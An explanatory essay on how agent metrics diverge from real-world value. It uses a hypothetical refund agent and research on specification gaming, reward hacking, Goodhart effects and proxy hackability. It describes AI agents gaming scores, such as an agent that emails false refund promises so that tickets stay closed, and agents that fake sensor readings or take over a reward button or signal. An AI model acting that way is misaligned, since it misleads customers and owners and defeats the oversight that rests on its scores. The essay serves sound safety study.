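# Objectives for AI agents in bounded task environments, and how to check that they still track real-world value

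## Agents, task environments and what a score stands for

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by acting over many steps. A model, usually a large language model, reads its instructions, picks an action such as a database query or an email, reads the result and picks the next action. One attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the last action, is a *run*. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this a "trial". It adds that a test of an agent always tests both the model and the software that passes on its tool calls and returns the results.

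Every run takes place in a *task environment*, which consists of the states the agent can reach, its tools, its budget of money or steps, the feedback it gets and the point at which the task ends. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes current language models as being trained in the same arrangement, where the model gets a task and a set of actions, and a grader scores its attempts. A *grader* is whatever turns a finished run into a number, called the *metric*. It can be a short program, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a person.

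An agent's owner runs it to bring about some change in the world, not to raise a metric. That change is the *intended outcome*, whether or not anyone has written it down. The agent receives a *specification*, which consists of its instructions, its limits and the rule for scoring it. The specification can refer only to what the task environment represents. The *boundary* separates what the environment represents from what it leaves out, and part of the intended outcome nearly always lies outside it.

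### The refund agent

Suppose a hypothetical web shop uses an agent to handle 20,000 refund tickets a week. The agent can read orders, issue refunds and send email. It may make at most 50 tool calls and spend at most $0.40 per ticket, which limits it to a million calls and $8,000 a week. A run ends when the agent closes the ticket or exhausts its budget. If the budget runs out first, the shop's staff take over the ticket. The task ends later than the run, because a ticket scores 1 if the agent closed it and the customer did not reopen it within seven days, and 0 otherwise.

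The owner wants problems fixed at a fair cost and customers who return. Each of these wishes straddles the boundary.

| What the owner cares about | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is fixed | Ticket status; any reopening within seven days | Whether the parcel came, or the customer simply gave up |
| The cost is fair | Order price, amount refunded, the agent's own spending | Whether the complaint was true and the shop owed the money |
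| The customer returns | Earlier orders on the account | Orders after the seventh day; what the customer tells friends |

A scoring rule may not use every relevant fact in the environment. The shop's database holds the amount of every refund, but the rule doesn't use it, so a $200 refund for a $20 fault scores 1, the same as a $20 refund. The owner could fix that in an afternoon by rewriting the rule. But rewriting the rule couldn't make the score depend on whether the complaint was true, because the environment doesn't hold that fact.

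Anthropic's own refund example has a much fuller rule. The ticket must show as resolved and the refund as processed, the amount may not exceed 100, the agent must verify the customer's identity, the exchange may take no more than ten turns, and a language model checks the replies for empathy and clear explanation. These checks use only the database and the transcript (the full record of the run), and neither includes the customer's next purchase.

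The guide also uses "outcome" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean the final state of the environment when the run stops. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome in this sense is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the database is better than believing the agent's message, but it still covers only what happens inside the environment. The traveller wants to board a plane, and the reservation is good evidence, but not proof, that she will.

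A score means little unless the reader knows the environment that produced it. The refund agent's score, for example, means something different whenever the shop changes a tool, the budget or the end point.

Changing the agent's tools changes what a score of 1 stands for. If the shop removes the refund tool, the agent can close tickets only by writing emails, so a 1 stands for a customer who stopped complaining without getting any money. Adding access to the courier's delivery scans lets the agent check a claim that a parcel never came, so a 1 is more likely to stand for a refund that the shop owed.

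The budget has a similar effect. At $0.05 a ticket, the agent might manage one look at the order and one refund, so the score would mostly measure how many complaints a quick payment settles. The budget also includes the number of attempts. Anthropic contrasts pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and a pass^3 of 0.75³, about 42%. The 98% may matter to a programmer who can throw away two bad drafts, but it is irrelevant to the shop's customers, who each get one attempt.

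Changing the end point can change the score even when the agent's behavior stays the same. Suppose the agent closes 18,000 of the week's 20,000 tickets. Customers reopen 1,000 of those within seven days and another 1,000 between days 8 and 30, perhaps because a refund is missing from their bank statement. The score is 85% (17,000 of 20,000) with a seven-day limit and 80% (16,000 of 20,000) with a thirty-day limit.

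### Small worlds and the grand world

The statistician Leonard Savage worked on a version of this problem long before anyone built such agents. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) starts from an ideal that he knew to be impossible, in which a person surveys every possible state of the world and decides, once, how to live. Real people use a *small world*, a simplified picture of the *grand world* that suits the choice at hand. The small world merges possibilities rather than leaving them out. For example, if the question is whether the one brown egg in a dozen is rotten, "rotten" is a single state of the small world. It covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the whole dozen, one for each combination of good and bad among the other eleven eggs.

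Results get the same treatment as states. In Savage's example, Jones can buy either a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep his money. In the simplest analysis, he chooses among three sure enjoyments. But the convertible makes up for its fragility only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a poor buy if someone in his family is about to fall ill and leave him short of cash. An act, in Savage's theory, is a function that attaches a consequence to each state of the world, and he writes that "a small-world consequence is a grand-world act." A result treated as final in the small world is therefore an uncertain prospect in the grand world, and its value depends on facts that are not yet settled.

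A ticket that scores 1 is a prospect of this kind, but we can still treat it as a single result under a condition that Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large*. Their example is a "safe" million dollars, which is really a gamble because a lawsuit or an illness can undo it. Standard expected utility theory lets us treat the million as one outcome, provided that its value equals the probability-weighted average value of everything it may lead to.

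For the shop, a problem fixed at a fair price might be worth $10 to the owner, while a refund the shop did not owe costs $30 and a customer who gives up and leaves costs $20. If these outcomes make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the tickets that score 1 in one week, a score of 1 is worth $8 − $3 − $2 = $3 on average. If they make up 60%, 20% and 20% in the other week, it is worth $6 − $6 − $4 = −$4, even though the dashboard shows 85% in both weeks.

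Savage also asked when a small world gives the right answers, and he found a condition. Let f and g be two small-world consequences, B any event that the small world can describe, and E the expected value in the grand world. Then the small world is sound (a "microcosm", in his vocabulary) if

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

for every such pair and every B with a probability above zero. In words, the average advantage of f over g must be the same whichever small-world event occurs. A lottery passes easily, because the value of a car to its winner does not depend on which number came out of the drum. The shop's scoring rule probably fails. Let f be "closed and quiet", g "reopened", and B "the customer is a first-time buyer", which the order history shows. If a quiet ticket beats a reopened one by $12 for new buyers and by $2 for everyone else, the condition does not hold, and a rule that pays 1 for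 each misstates what the owner should prefer.

Such a failure may not be visible from inside the small world. Savage calls a small world a "pseudo-microcosm" if it obeys all his rules of consistent choice, whether or not its probabilities match those of the grand world, and he constructs a mathematical example in which they do not match. He thought the danger of being misled by such a mismatch was remote, but conceded that he had no practical test for it and that choosing a small world might always remain a matter of judgement and experience. He felt safest with lotteries, where the draw is unrelated to the worth of the prizes. There is much less reason to feel safe with a refund agent, because it chooses how each ticket is closed and so changes the mix of real outcomes that a score of 1 represents.

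Decision theorists disagree about how widely the warning applies. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads Savage as limiting his whole theory to small worlds, and objects to modern Bayesians applying it everywhere. Savage's harshest words, "utterly ridiculous", are about the demand that a person plan an entire life in one decision. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which a limited picture is adequate for someone whose awareness grows over time. The shop is in roughly that position if it learns in March what it should have been recording since January.

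### Specification gaming

An agent can follow its scoring rule exactly and leave the owner with nothing of value. This is usually called specification gaming, which the DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its opening example is a robot arm from a 2017 experiment. The designers wanted the arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Instead of stacking the blocks, the arm turned the red one upside down, which raised its bottom face.

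When the metric is a training reward, gaming it is commonly called *reward hacking*. This is still a concern with language models. The people Epoch AI interviewed about training environments for these models consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key mark of quality.

The definition of gaming doesn't require intent, although the word suggests cheating. Krakovna and colleagues remark that the flipped block is good news for someone testing a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found a new way to reach its objective. It is bad news only for someone who wants the blocks stacked. A better rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

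Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so a false assumption about the environment is also a specification error. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designer had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. They call this a failure of abstraction, and Savage's merged states help explain it. Suppose the refund agent issues no refund but tells the customer that the money will arrive within ten working days. The customer waits, and after seven days the ticket scores 1. The shop's small world has one state, "quiet", for both satisfied customers and customers who are still waiting, and the agent's policy exploits the lack of distinction between them.

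That email bears on another assumption on DeepMind's list, that an agent's actions cannot affect the specification itself. The assumption holds in a sealed simulator, but it is doubtful for an agent whose score depends on the silence of the people it writes to.

### Wrong rule, faulty grader, weak agent

A bad result on a ticket can have three quite different causes. Take a customer whose $60 kettle never arrived.

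In the first case, the agent sends the email about ten working days but pays nothing. The grader correctly computes the ticket's score as 1, but the rule it applies is wrong.

In the second case, the agent refunds the $60, the customer replies "thank you", and the grader, a program that counts any reply as a reopening, records a 0. The rule was reasonable, but the grader applied it incorrectly. The score can also be too high. If the customer complains again from a second email address, the shop's system opens a new ticket and the old one keeps its 1.

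In the third case the agent lacks the ability to do the job. It refunds a toaster from the wrong order, the customer writes back angrily, and the ticket correctly scores 0.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes similar distinctions, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal specification* is everything the designer wants, including that nothing gets broken on the way. The *design specification* is the formula the designer writes, such as a reward for keeping clear of other objects with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is what the robot actually does. The email about ten working days is an example of a gap between the ideal and design specifications, and the toaster is an example of a gap between the design and revealed specifications. The scheme has no separate category for a grader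 that misapplies a sound rule, which matters more now that language models do much of the grading. Rudner and Toner also warn that a well-specified system can still do harm, either through a fault unrelated to its specification or because its designer means harm.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise separates research on defining a system's purpose from research on assessing whether the system works as specified. The refund agent with its ten-day email would do well in such an assessment even though its purpose was badly defined.

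The causes of a low score are easy to confuse, because any of them can make the agent look weak. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. A capable agent might then fail just by saving the script elsewhere, and testers would say that such a task lacks *task validity*. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model.

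Better training would fix the toaster case because the score there was correct. It does not fix a wrong rule or a faulty grader, and it may do harm. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the specification, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted.

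## Why an objective that is exact in the environment can fail in the world

Even if the web shop's repaired grader applies its rule exactly and the agent is competent, the score can rank a worse agent above a better one. The run may end before its harmful effects appear. The metric may omit something the owner values. Selecting for high scores may favour lucky errors. The agent may also move into situations where the metric no longer tracks what the owner values. These mechanisms rest on different assumptions, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

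### Costs that arrive after the run

A run passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and earns a reward r at each step. Its total in the environment is

M = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

The world carries on after step T. A total that tracked it would be

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + V(s_T),

where V(s_T) is the expected value, to the owner, of everything that follows from the final state. The task environment sets V(s_T) to zero for every final state. In Savage's terms, it treats a small-world consequence as final when it is still a gamble in the grand world.

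Leaving V(s_T), the value of what comes later, out of the score does no harm if it is the same whatever the agent does, because adding the same amount to every total doesn't change their order. The omission matters when the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, affects that later value. The score then ranks two policies wrongly whenever the lower-scoring policy leads to a later value that is higher by more than the gap in score.

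If a shop has 1,000 refund tickets and each resolution is worth $10, an agent that checks every claim and resolves 800 tickets earns the shop $8,000. An agent that refunds on demand resolves 950, worth $9,500, but 150 of its refunds, at $40 each, go to people with no valid claim. The shop finds this out weeks later, when the courier produces signed delivery slips. Subtracting the $6,000 in invalid refunds leaves $3,500, less than half of what the careful agent earned, although the agent that refunded on demand scored 95% and the careful agent scored 80%.

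The reversal depends on the size of the later cost. The generous agent's 150 extra resolutions are worth $1,500, so it would be the better agent if an unjustified refund cost less than $10, or if it paid out no more than 37 of them at $40. But $40 may be too low. If customers learn that complaining always gets a refund, they will make more false complaints next month, and V(s_T) has to include those too.

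One repair is to lengthen the run until it takes in more of the consequences. With real customers, this means waiting longer for each score. A simulated shop removes the wait, but its errors accumulate with every simulated step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) works out how fast. It treats a simulator as a set of probabilities for the next state, given the current state and action, and calls a simulator and the world an "exploitable" pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Let δ be the largest gap between simulator and world in the probability of any next-step event, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Then no two policies can swap places by more than ε on both sides as long as the planning horizon, in steps, is at most

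H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

The horizon here is the "effective" one, 1/(1 − γ), where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the owner tolerates a swap worth one step's full reward (ε = 1), a simulator with δ = 0.01 is safe for 11 steps and one with δ = 0.0001 for 101. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate therefore makes the horizon about nine times as long. The formula covers the worst case, and many simulators will do better, but it means that a designer can't make up for a short run simply by simulating a long one.

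The owner could instead add an estimate of V(s_T) to the score, for instance by deducting a predicted cost for each refund. This helps if the estimate is good, but it also rewards the agent for finding refunds whose cost is underestimated.

### Attributes the metric leaves out

Waiting longer doesn't help if the metric doesn't measure the loss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an owner who cares about L attributes of the world but can write a metric on only J of them, with J smaller than L. A state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The owner's utility W(s) and a cost C(s) both rise with each number. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. From some starting state, the agent moves through feasible states, always improving its metric,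 which either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

If this process settles, every attribute missing from the metric ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could score higher by lowering it a little and putting the freed resource into an attribute in the metric, so the process would not have settled.

The main theorem gives two conditions that together make ending at the floor a disaster. First, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worse than u. Second, some omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, the agent drives utility to u or below, however low the owner sets u, for every choice of the J attributes and every metric that rises with them. The first condition is also necessary.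 Without it, an agent can push some incomplete metric to its maximum while utility keeps returning to u or better.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource used to increase it, (∂W/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i). The condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, if W and C are each a sum of terms that depend on one attribute each, and if the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never approach zero.

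Their example is a system that recommends content. Its owner values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state puts 5 into each, for a total of 20. If the metric includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, the system puts about 7.07 into each and nothing into the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the system starts from a ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being, utility rises and then falls as it optimizes the metric. The same happens if the metric includes any other pair of attributes. The example is milder than the theorem because negative values also add to the sum of squares, so the limit on that sum keeps the loss finite.

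For the refund agent, the floor is the more useful of the two conditions. If the shop lets it refund any amount, the omitted attribute "money kept" has a very low floor. Capping each refund at the price of the order raises that floor. The metric still omits money kept, but the agent can now lose no more than the price of the order on each ticket.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work in their model. If the agent holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, the owner can use her own utility function, with those values filled in, as the metric. Each gain in the metric is then an equal gain in utility. Holding the omitted attributes fixed is hard in practice because the designer has to stop the agent from changing things that nobody has listed. Designers try to do this with penalties for side effects.

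Alternatively, the owner can keep revising the metric. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an agent might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a small gain in the metric, and the owner's safest move is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, one that lowers an omitted attribute only when it must do so to raise one in the metric. If the metric contains the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities, then whenever an efficient agent raises the metric by a small enough step, it also raises utility. The owner must revise the metric before the agent has moved too far, so the agent can move only as fast as the owner's revisions allow. The shop might start by rewarding closed tickets and switch to rewarding lower refund costs once closures are plentiful and refunds are the bigger problem.

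Combining both ideas gives the strongest result. The owner repeatedly puts the most and the least sensitive attributes into the metric, while the agent leaves all the others unchanged. This process converges on the best feasible state if W is concave and C is convex. But the owner must know how much she cares about each attribute at every moment, which is a large part of what the incomplete metric lacked.

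### Selecting for error

Even a metric that covers everything the owner values will contain some error, and choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest error. This needs no agent that reshapes the world, only a choice among candidates. Write the metric as

U = V + E,

where V now stands for a candidate's true value and E for whatever moves the metric without changing the value. An agent may have a high U because it handles tickets well or because its test week happened to bring patient customers.

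Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. U then has a variance of 2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected U of 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. For normal variables,

average V given U = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = U/2,

so the winner's expected V is about 2.29. An owner who takes the winning score at face value expects twice what she will get.

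Selecting on U still helped, because the winner's expected V is far above the average candidate's, which is 0, and selecting on V itself would have raised it only to 3.24. Searching more candidates also helps. The best of ten has an expected U of 2.18 and an expected V of 1.09, about half the expected V of the best of 1,000. With a noisier metric, whose error has a standard deviation of 3, the best of 1,000 has a higher expected U, about 10.2, but a lower expected V, about 1.0.

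Selection works differently if the error has a *heavy tail*, which means that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a selector who accepts only candidates with U above some threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If E is independent of V and its tail is light enough, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the accepted candidates grows without bound. If E is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V of the accepted candidates returns to the average of the unselected population, because a very high U most likely comes from one enormous error added to an ordinary V. For example, if the shop scores agents by money saved and a currency bug occasionally records a $60 saving as $60,000, the top agent out of a thousand is the one that encountered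 the bug.

A common safeguard has the same weakness. Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually penalise it for drifting away from the original model. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models behave identically and grows when one often does what the other rarely does. Suppose the original model's rewards follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve centred on zero. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 to one in a hundred lifts the average reward by about 15 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 lifts the average by the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy tails, some policies reach any chosen average reward with almost no measured drift,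 and these policies may be no more useful than the original model. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would grow together.

A metric with an upper limit, such as the shop's 0-or-1 ticket score, avoids this failure. But clipping a metric causes a different problem when the true value is heavy-tailed, as it is for an agent that trades shares, because making a huge gain or loss then affects the agent's score no more than reaching the limit does.

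The reassuring half of the result, that the average V of the selected candidates grows without bound as selection tightens, requires the error to be independent of V. It is not enough for the error to have a light tail and average zero at every level of V. For example, suppose V is standard normal and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Only mediocre candidates then have any error, and those with large positive errors fill the top of the ranking. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average V at 0, while direct calculation gives 1, the upper edge of the noisy band, but both limits are finite.

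Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, which are models trained to score a language model's answers as people would. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Its scores for random strings were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, but using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The evidence therefore favours light tails, at least in these models. But earlier experiments had shown true quality falling under continued optimisation, which light-tailed errors that are independent of value can't explain. They conclude that error and value probably depend on each other.

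### Correlation that holds only under ordinary behaviour

Whether a metric tracks the intended outcome can depend on how the agent itself behaves. A metric is usually chosen because it correlated with that outcome in the past, when people were behaving as they usually do. An agent that optimises the metric may behave differently.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains even one pair of policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. A tie under either function doesn't count. If a metric and the true reward are unhackable, switching to a policy in the set that scores higher on the metric never lowers the true reward.

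Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A metric that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more. A metric that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom half the time then scores 1.5 and is worth 1.5, while cleaning the attic and kitchen scores only 1 but is worth 2.

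The general theorem covers any set of policies that contains an *open* subset, roughly a policy together with every slight change to its action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. An agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between its best and worst policies illustrates why. For any other policy π, one coin matches π on the true reward and one matches it on the metric. If these coins have different weights, a coin weighted halfway between them beats π on one measure and loses to it on the other. An unhackable pair therefore needs the same coin for every π, so the two measures agree on the whole ranking.

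By this standard almost every useful metric is hackable, including many that have caused no trouble. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a definition closer to how people choose metrics. They start from a *reference policy*, the ordinary behaviour under which someone first noticed that the metric correlates with the true reward. A metric is a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Hacking means that a policy optimised for the metric earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and average speed is the metric for short commutes. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely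 while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

This definition comes with a guarantee. Let ΔM be the new policy's gain over the reference policy on the metric and ΔR its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

ΔR ≥ (1/r) × [ ΔM − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, the share of time each policy spends taking each action in each situation. It grows quickly when the new policy often does what the reference policy seldom did. If the shop's staff refund without checking on 5% of tickets and the agent does so on 10%, χ² on that one distinction is about 0.05. If the agent does so on 50%, it is about 4.3. If the agent does something the staff never did, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

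With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a metric gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a metric gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any. In general, the metric gain must exceed √(1 − r²) times √χ² to guarantee a true gain. The metric gain can never exceed √χ², so when the correlation is weak, only metric gains close to that maximum guarantee a true gain. At r = 0.4, the metric gain must be at least 92% of the maximum possible for the agent's departure from ordinary behaviour.

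The formula suggests training on the metric minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this objective in five settings: the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator whose metric omits the political damage from lockdowns, an insulin controller whose metric favours cheap treatment, a chatbot trained on a small reward model while a larger one supplied the true reward, and a toy garden where a robot gains metric reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

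| Setting | Reference policy | Metric alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

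Optimising the metric alone produced a worse policy than the reference policy in every setting. The insulin row shows why the penalty should apply to occupancy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties on occupancy and on the action distribution are equivalent, so the only remaining difference is whether the penalty uses χ² or KL.

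The gains should be discounted somewhat, because the table reports each method at its best penalty strength, judged by the true reward, which an owner can't look up outside a simulator. The χ² penalty did work over a wider range of strengths, but in the pandemic setting it recovered only about a ninth of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The definition of hacking is also lenient, since a policy that merely matches the reference counts as unhacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, so its proof that a repaired metric is free of hacking holds only in that limited sense.

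### When optimisation and policies are limited

Much of this mathematics concerns agents that optimize a metric to its limit or can adopt any policy. The refund agent has 50 tool calls per ticket, and its owner might train it for only a few days or just pick the better of two prompts, so it is unclear how much of the theory applies to her case.

Restricting the agent's policies gives limited protection. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues still holds if the agent uses only policies that are nearly optimal, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, some informative metric is unhackable without being a copy of the true ranking, provided that the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition, which was missing from the original result. The visit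 counts of two policies always lie on one line, so the result does not cover that case. A metric that distinguishes the careful agent from the generous one ranks them either as the owner would or in reverse. Even when the condition is met, the result guarantees only that a safe metric exists, not that the owner has found it. If the simulator's dynamics differ from the world's, there is no such guarantee even for a finite list.

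Skalse and colleagues note, however, that a hackable objective will not necessarily be hacked, and that their definition counts harmless disagreements. Under that definition, a dishwashing metric would be hackable if some policy solved climate change but left the plates dirty, although no agent will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They worry more about simple policies that score low on the metric but produce good results. An agent may follow such policies early in training, which gives people confidence in the metric, and then abandon them as its score rises.

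In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an extreme case of optimisation, in which an agent knows its environment completely and maximises a fixed metric on outcomes. For the average true value to stay above a safety threshold v, the metric must carry at least D/p bits of information about what the owner wants. Here D measures how far v lies above the value of optimising an arbitrary metric, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. They argue that this requirement cannot be met in practice, since one outcome may take terabytes to describe and a safe metric would have to cover millions or billions of them.

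That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. With v = 0.5, an arbitrary metric worth 0.01 and p of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. The bound becomes prohibitive only if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare among those an agent could reach. The basic theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the value of a very similar one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the difficulty remains.

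Their second, more encouraging result concerns restrained agents. They penalise the agent for moving away from policies chosen without knowledge of the environment or the owner's wishes. They show that, however little information a metric is allowed to carry, there is some metric and some positive amount of optimisation that beats those policies. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It is again an existence result, and the amount that works depends on a true reward that the owner cannot observe directly.

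So moderate optimisation helps, but it doesn't make the metric reliable. The refund agent's late costs arose from a choice between two ordinary policies, without any extreme optimisation. Even when the winner is chosen from ten candidates instead of a thousand, half of its expected score is error. Moderation helps more with omitted attributes and broken correlations, because the first steps away from ordinary behaviour may well bring real gains. But the owner can't use the metric to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall.

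### Which check could reveal which failure

Costs that arise after a ticket is closed appear only in later data. The shop can match closed tickets to delivery slips, disputed payments and repeat orders over the following months, and check whether the agent that closed more tickets also left the shop better off. A more accurate grader would not reveal these costs, because the count of 950 was already correct.

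An omitted attribute is harder to find because an unlisted quantity can't be tracked. The people most likely to find one are staff who compare whole cases and say which they would rather have handled, and evaluators who read closely what the agent did in a trial with real customers. Both groups need to be free to report whatever they notice, because a form with the metric's own headings would reproduce the omission.

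The first step in dealing with selection on error is to measure the winner again. A fresh test with independent errors would bring the 4.58 down to about 2.29. It would not expose an error that repeats, such as a grader's bias towards long apologies. To find those errors, the shop needs an audit sample, a random set of the chosen agent's runs that someone judges more carefully than the grader does. If heavy tails are possible, the auditor should also read the highest-scoring runs, because a random sample of 200 runs has only about a 2% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

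To find where the correlation between the metric and the audited value breaks, the shop can test the agent at several levels of optimisation pressure and audit its work at each level. It can also track how often the agent does things the shop's staff rarely did. Recomputing the correlation on the staff's old tickets will not reveal the break, no matter how many tickets are included.

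## Choosing what the objective refers to: sensor readings, records or states of the world

Whoever writes an objective first has to decide what must be true for the task to count as done. For the web shop, "the customer was refunded" might mean that the agent told the customer so, that a field in the ticket reads "refunded", or that the money is in the customer's account. These usually happen together. The choice matters when the agent can bring about one without the others, because optimisation favours the easiest way to achieve whichever one is scored.

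### A button and an apricot

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with an agent whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed of the room and a reward signal from a person who presses a button whenever she sees an apricot on the plate. The designers' goal is an *environmental goal*, which concerns the state of the world, but the reward is a *percept*, one of the agent's inputs. As long as only a real apricot makes her press the button, an agent that learns to get the reward also learns to put apricots on the plate.

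The agent could get the reward without doing what the designers wanted in four ways. It could fool the person with an easily made fake, gain control of the button, change the connection between the button and the signal it receives, or take over the signal itself. Better eyesight would help the person only with the fake, and locking the button would not stop the agent from changing the connection. The designers assumed there was only one route from the agent's actions to the reward, but each new ability may give the agent another.

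Good behaviour in training doesn't show that these routes are closed. Arbital proposes an untested toy problem in which the designers first restrict the agent to weak actions. With these actions, the reward is 1 exactly when an apricot is on the plate. The designers then allow stronger actions, which can change parts of the environment that never changed before, and some of these changes produce the reward more easily than an apricot does. Every training score was correct, yet an agent that learned to pursue the reward will now abandon apricots. A shop would run much the same experiment if it trained its refund agent with read-only access to tickets and then let the agent edit them.

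Even a careful choice of sensors leaves the goal ambiguous. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine training a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person's labels. Suppose the system could make an object that weighed as much as a sandwich and looked like one from the camera's and the person's angles. The training data would then fit "make this object" as well as "bring food". More sensors make the object harder to fake, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this will work against highly capable systems. They want a system that would rate a plan to fool every sensor at once poorly, even if it found one. The refund agent is much less capable, so a reading that is harder to fake may be enough.

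### Utility over a model of the world

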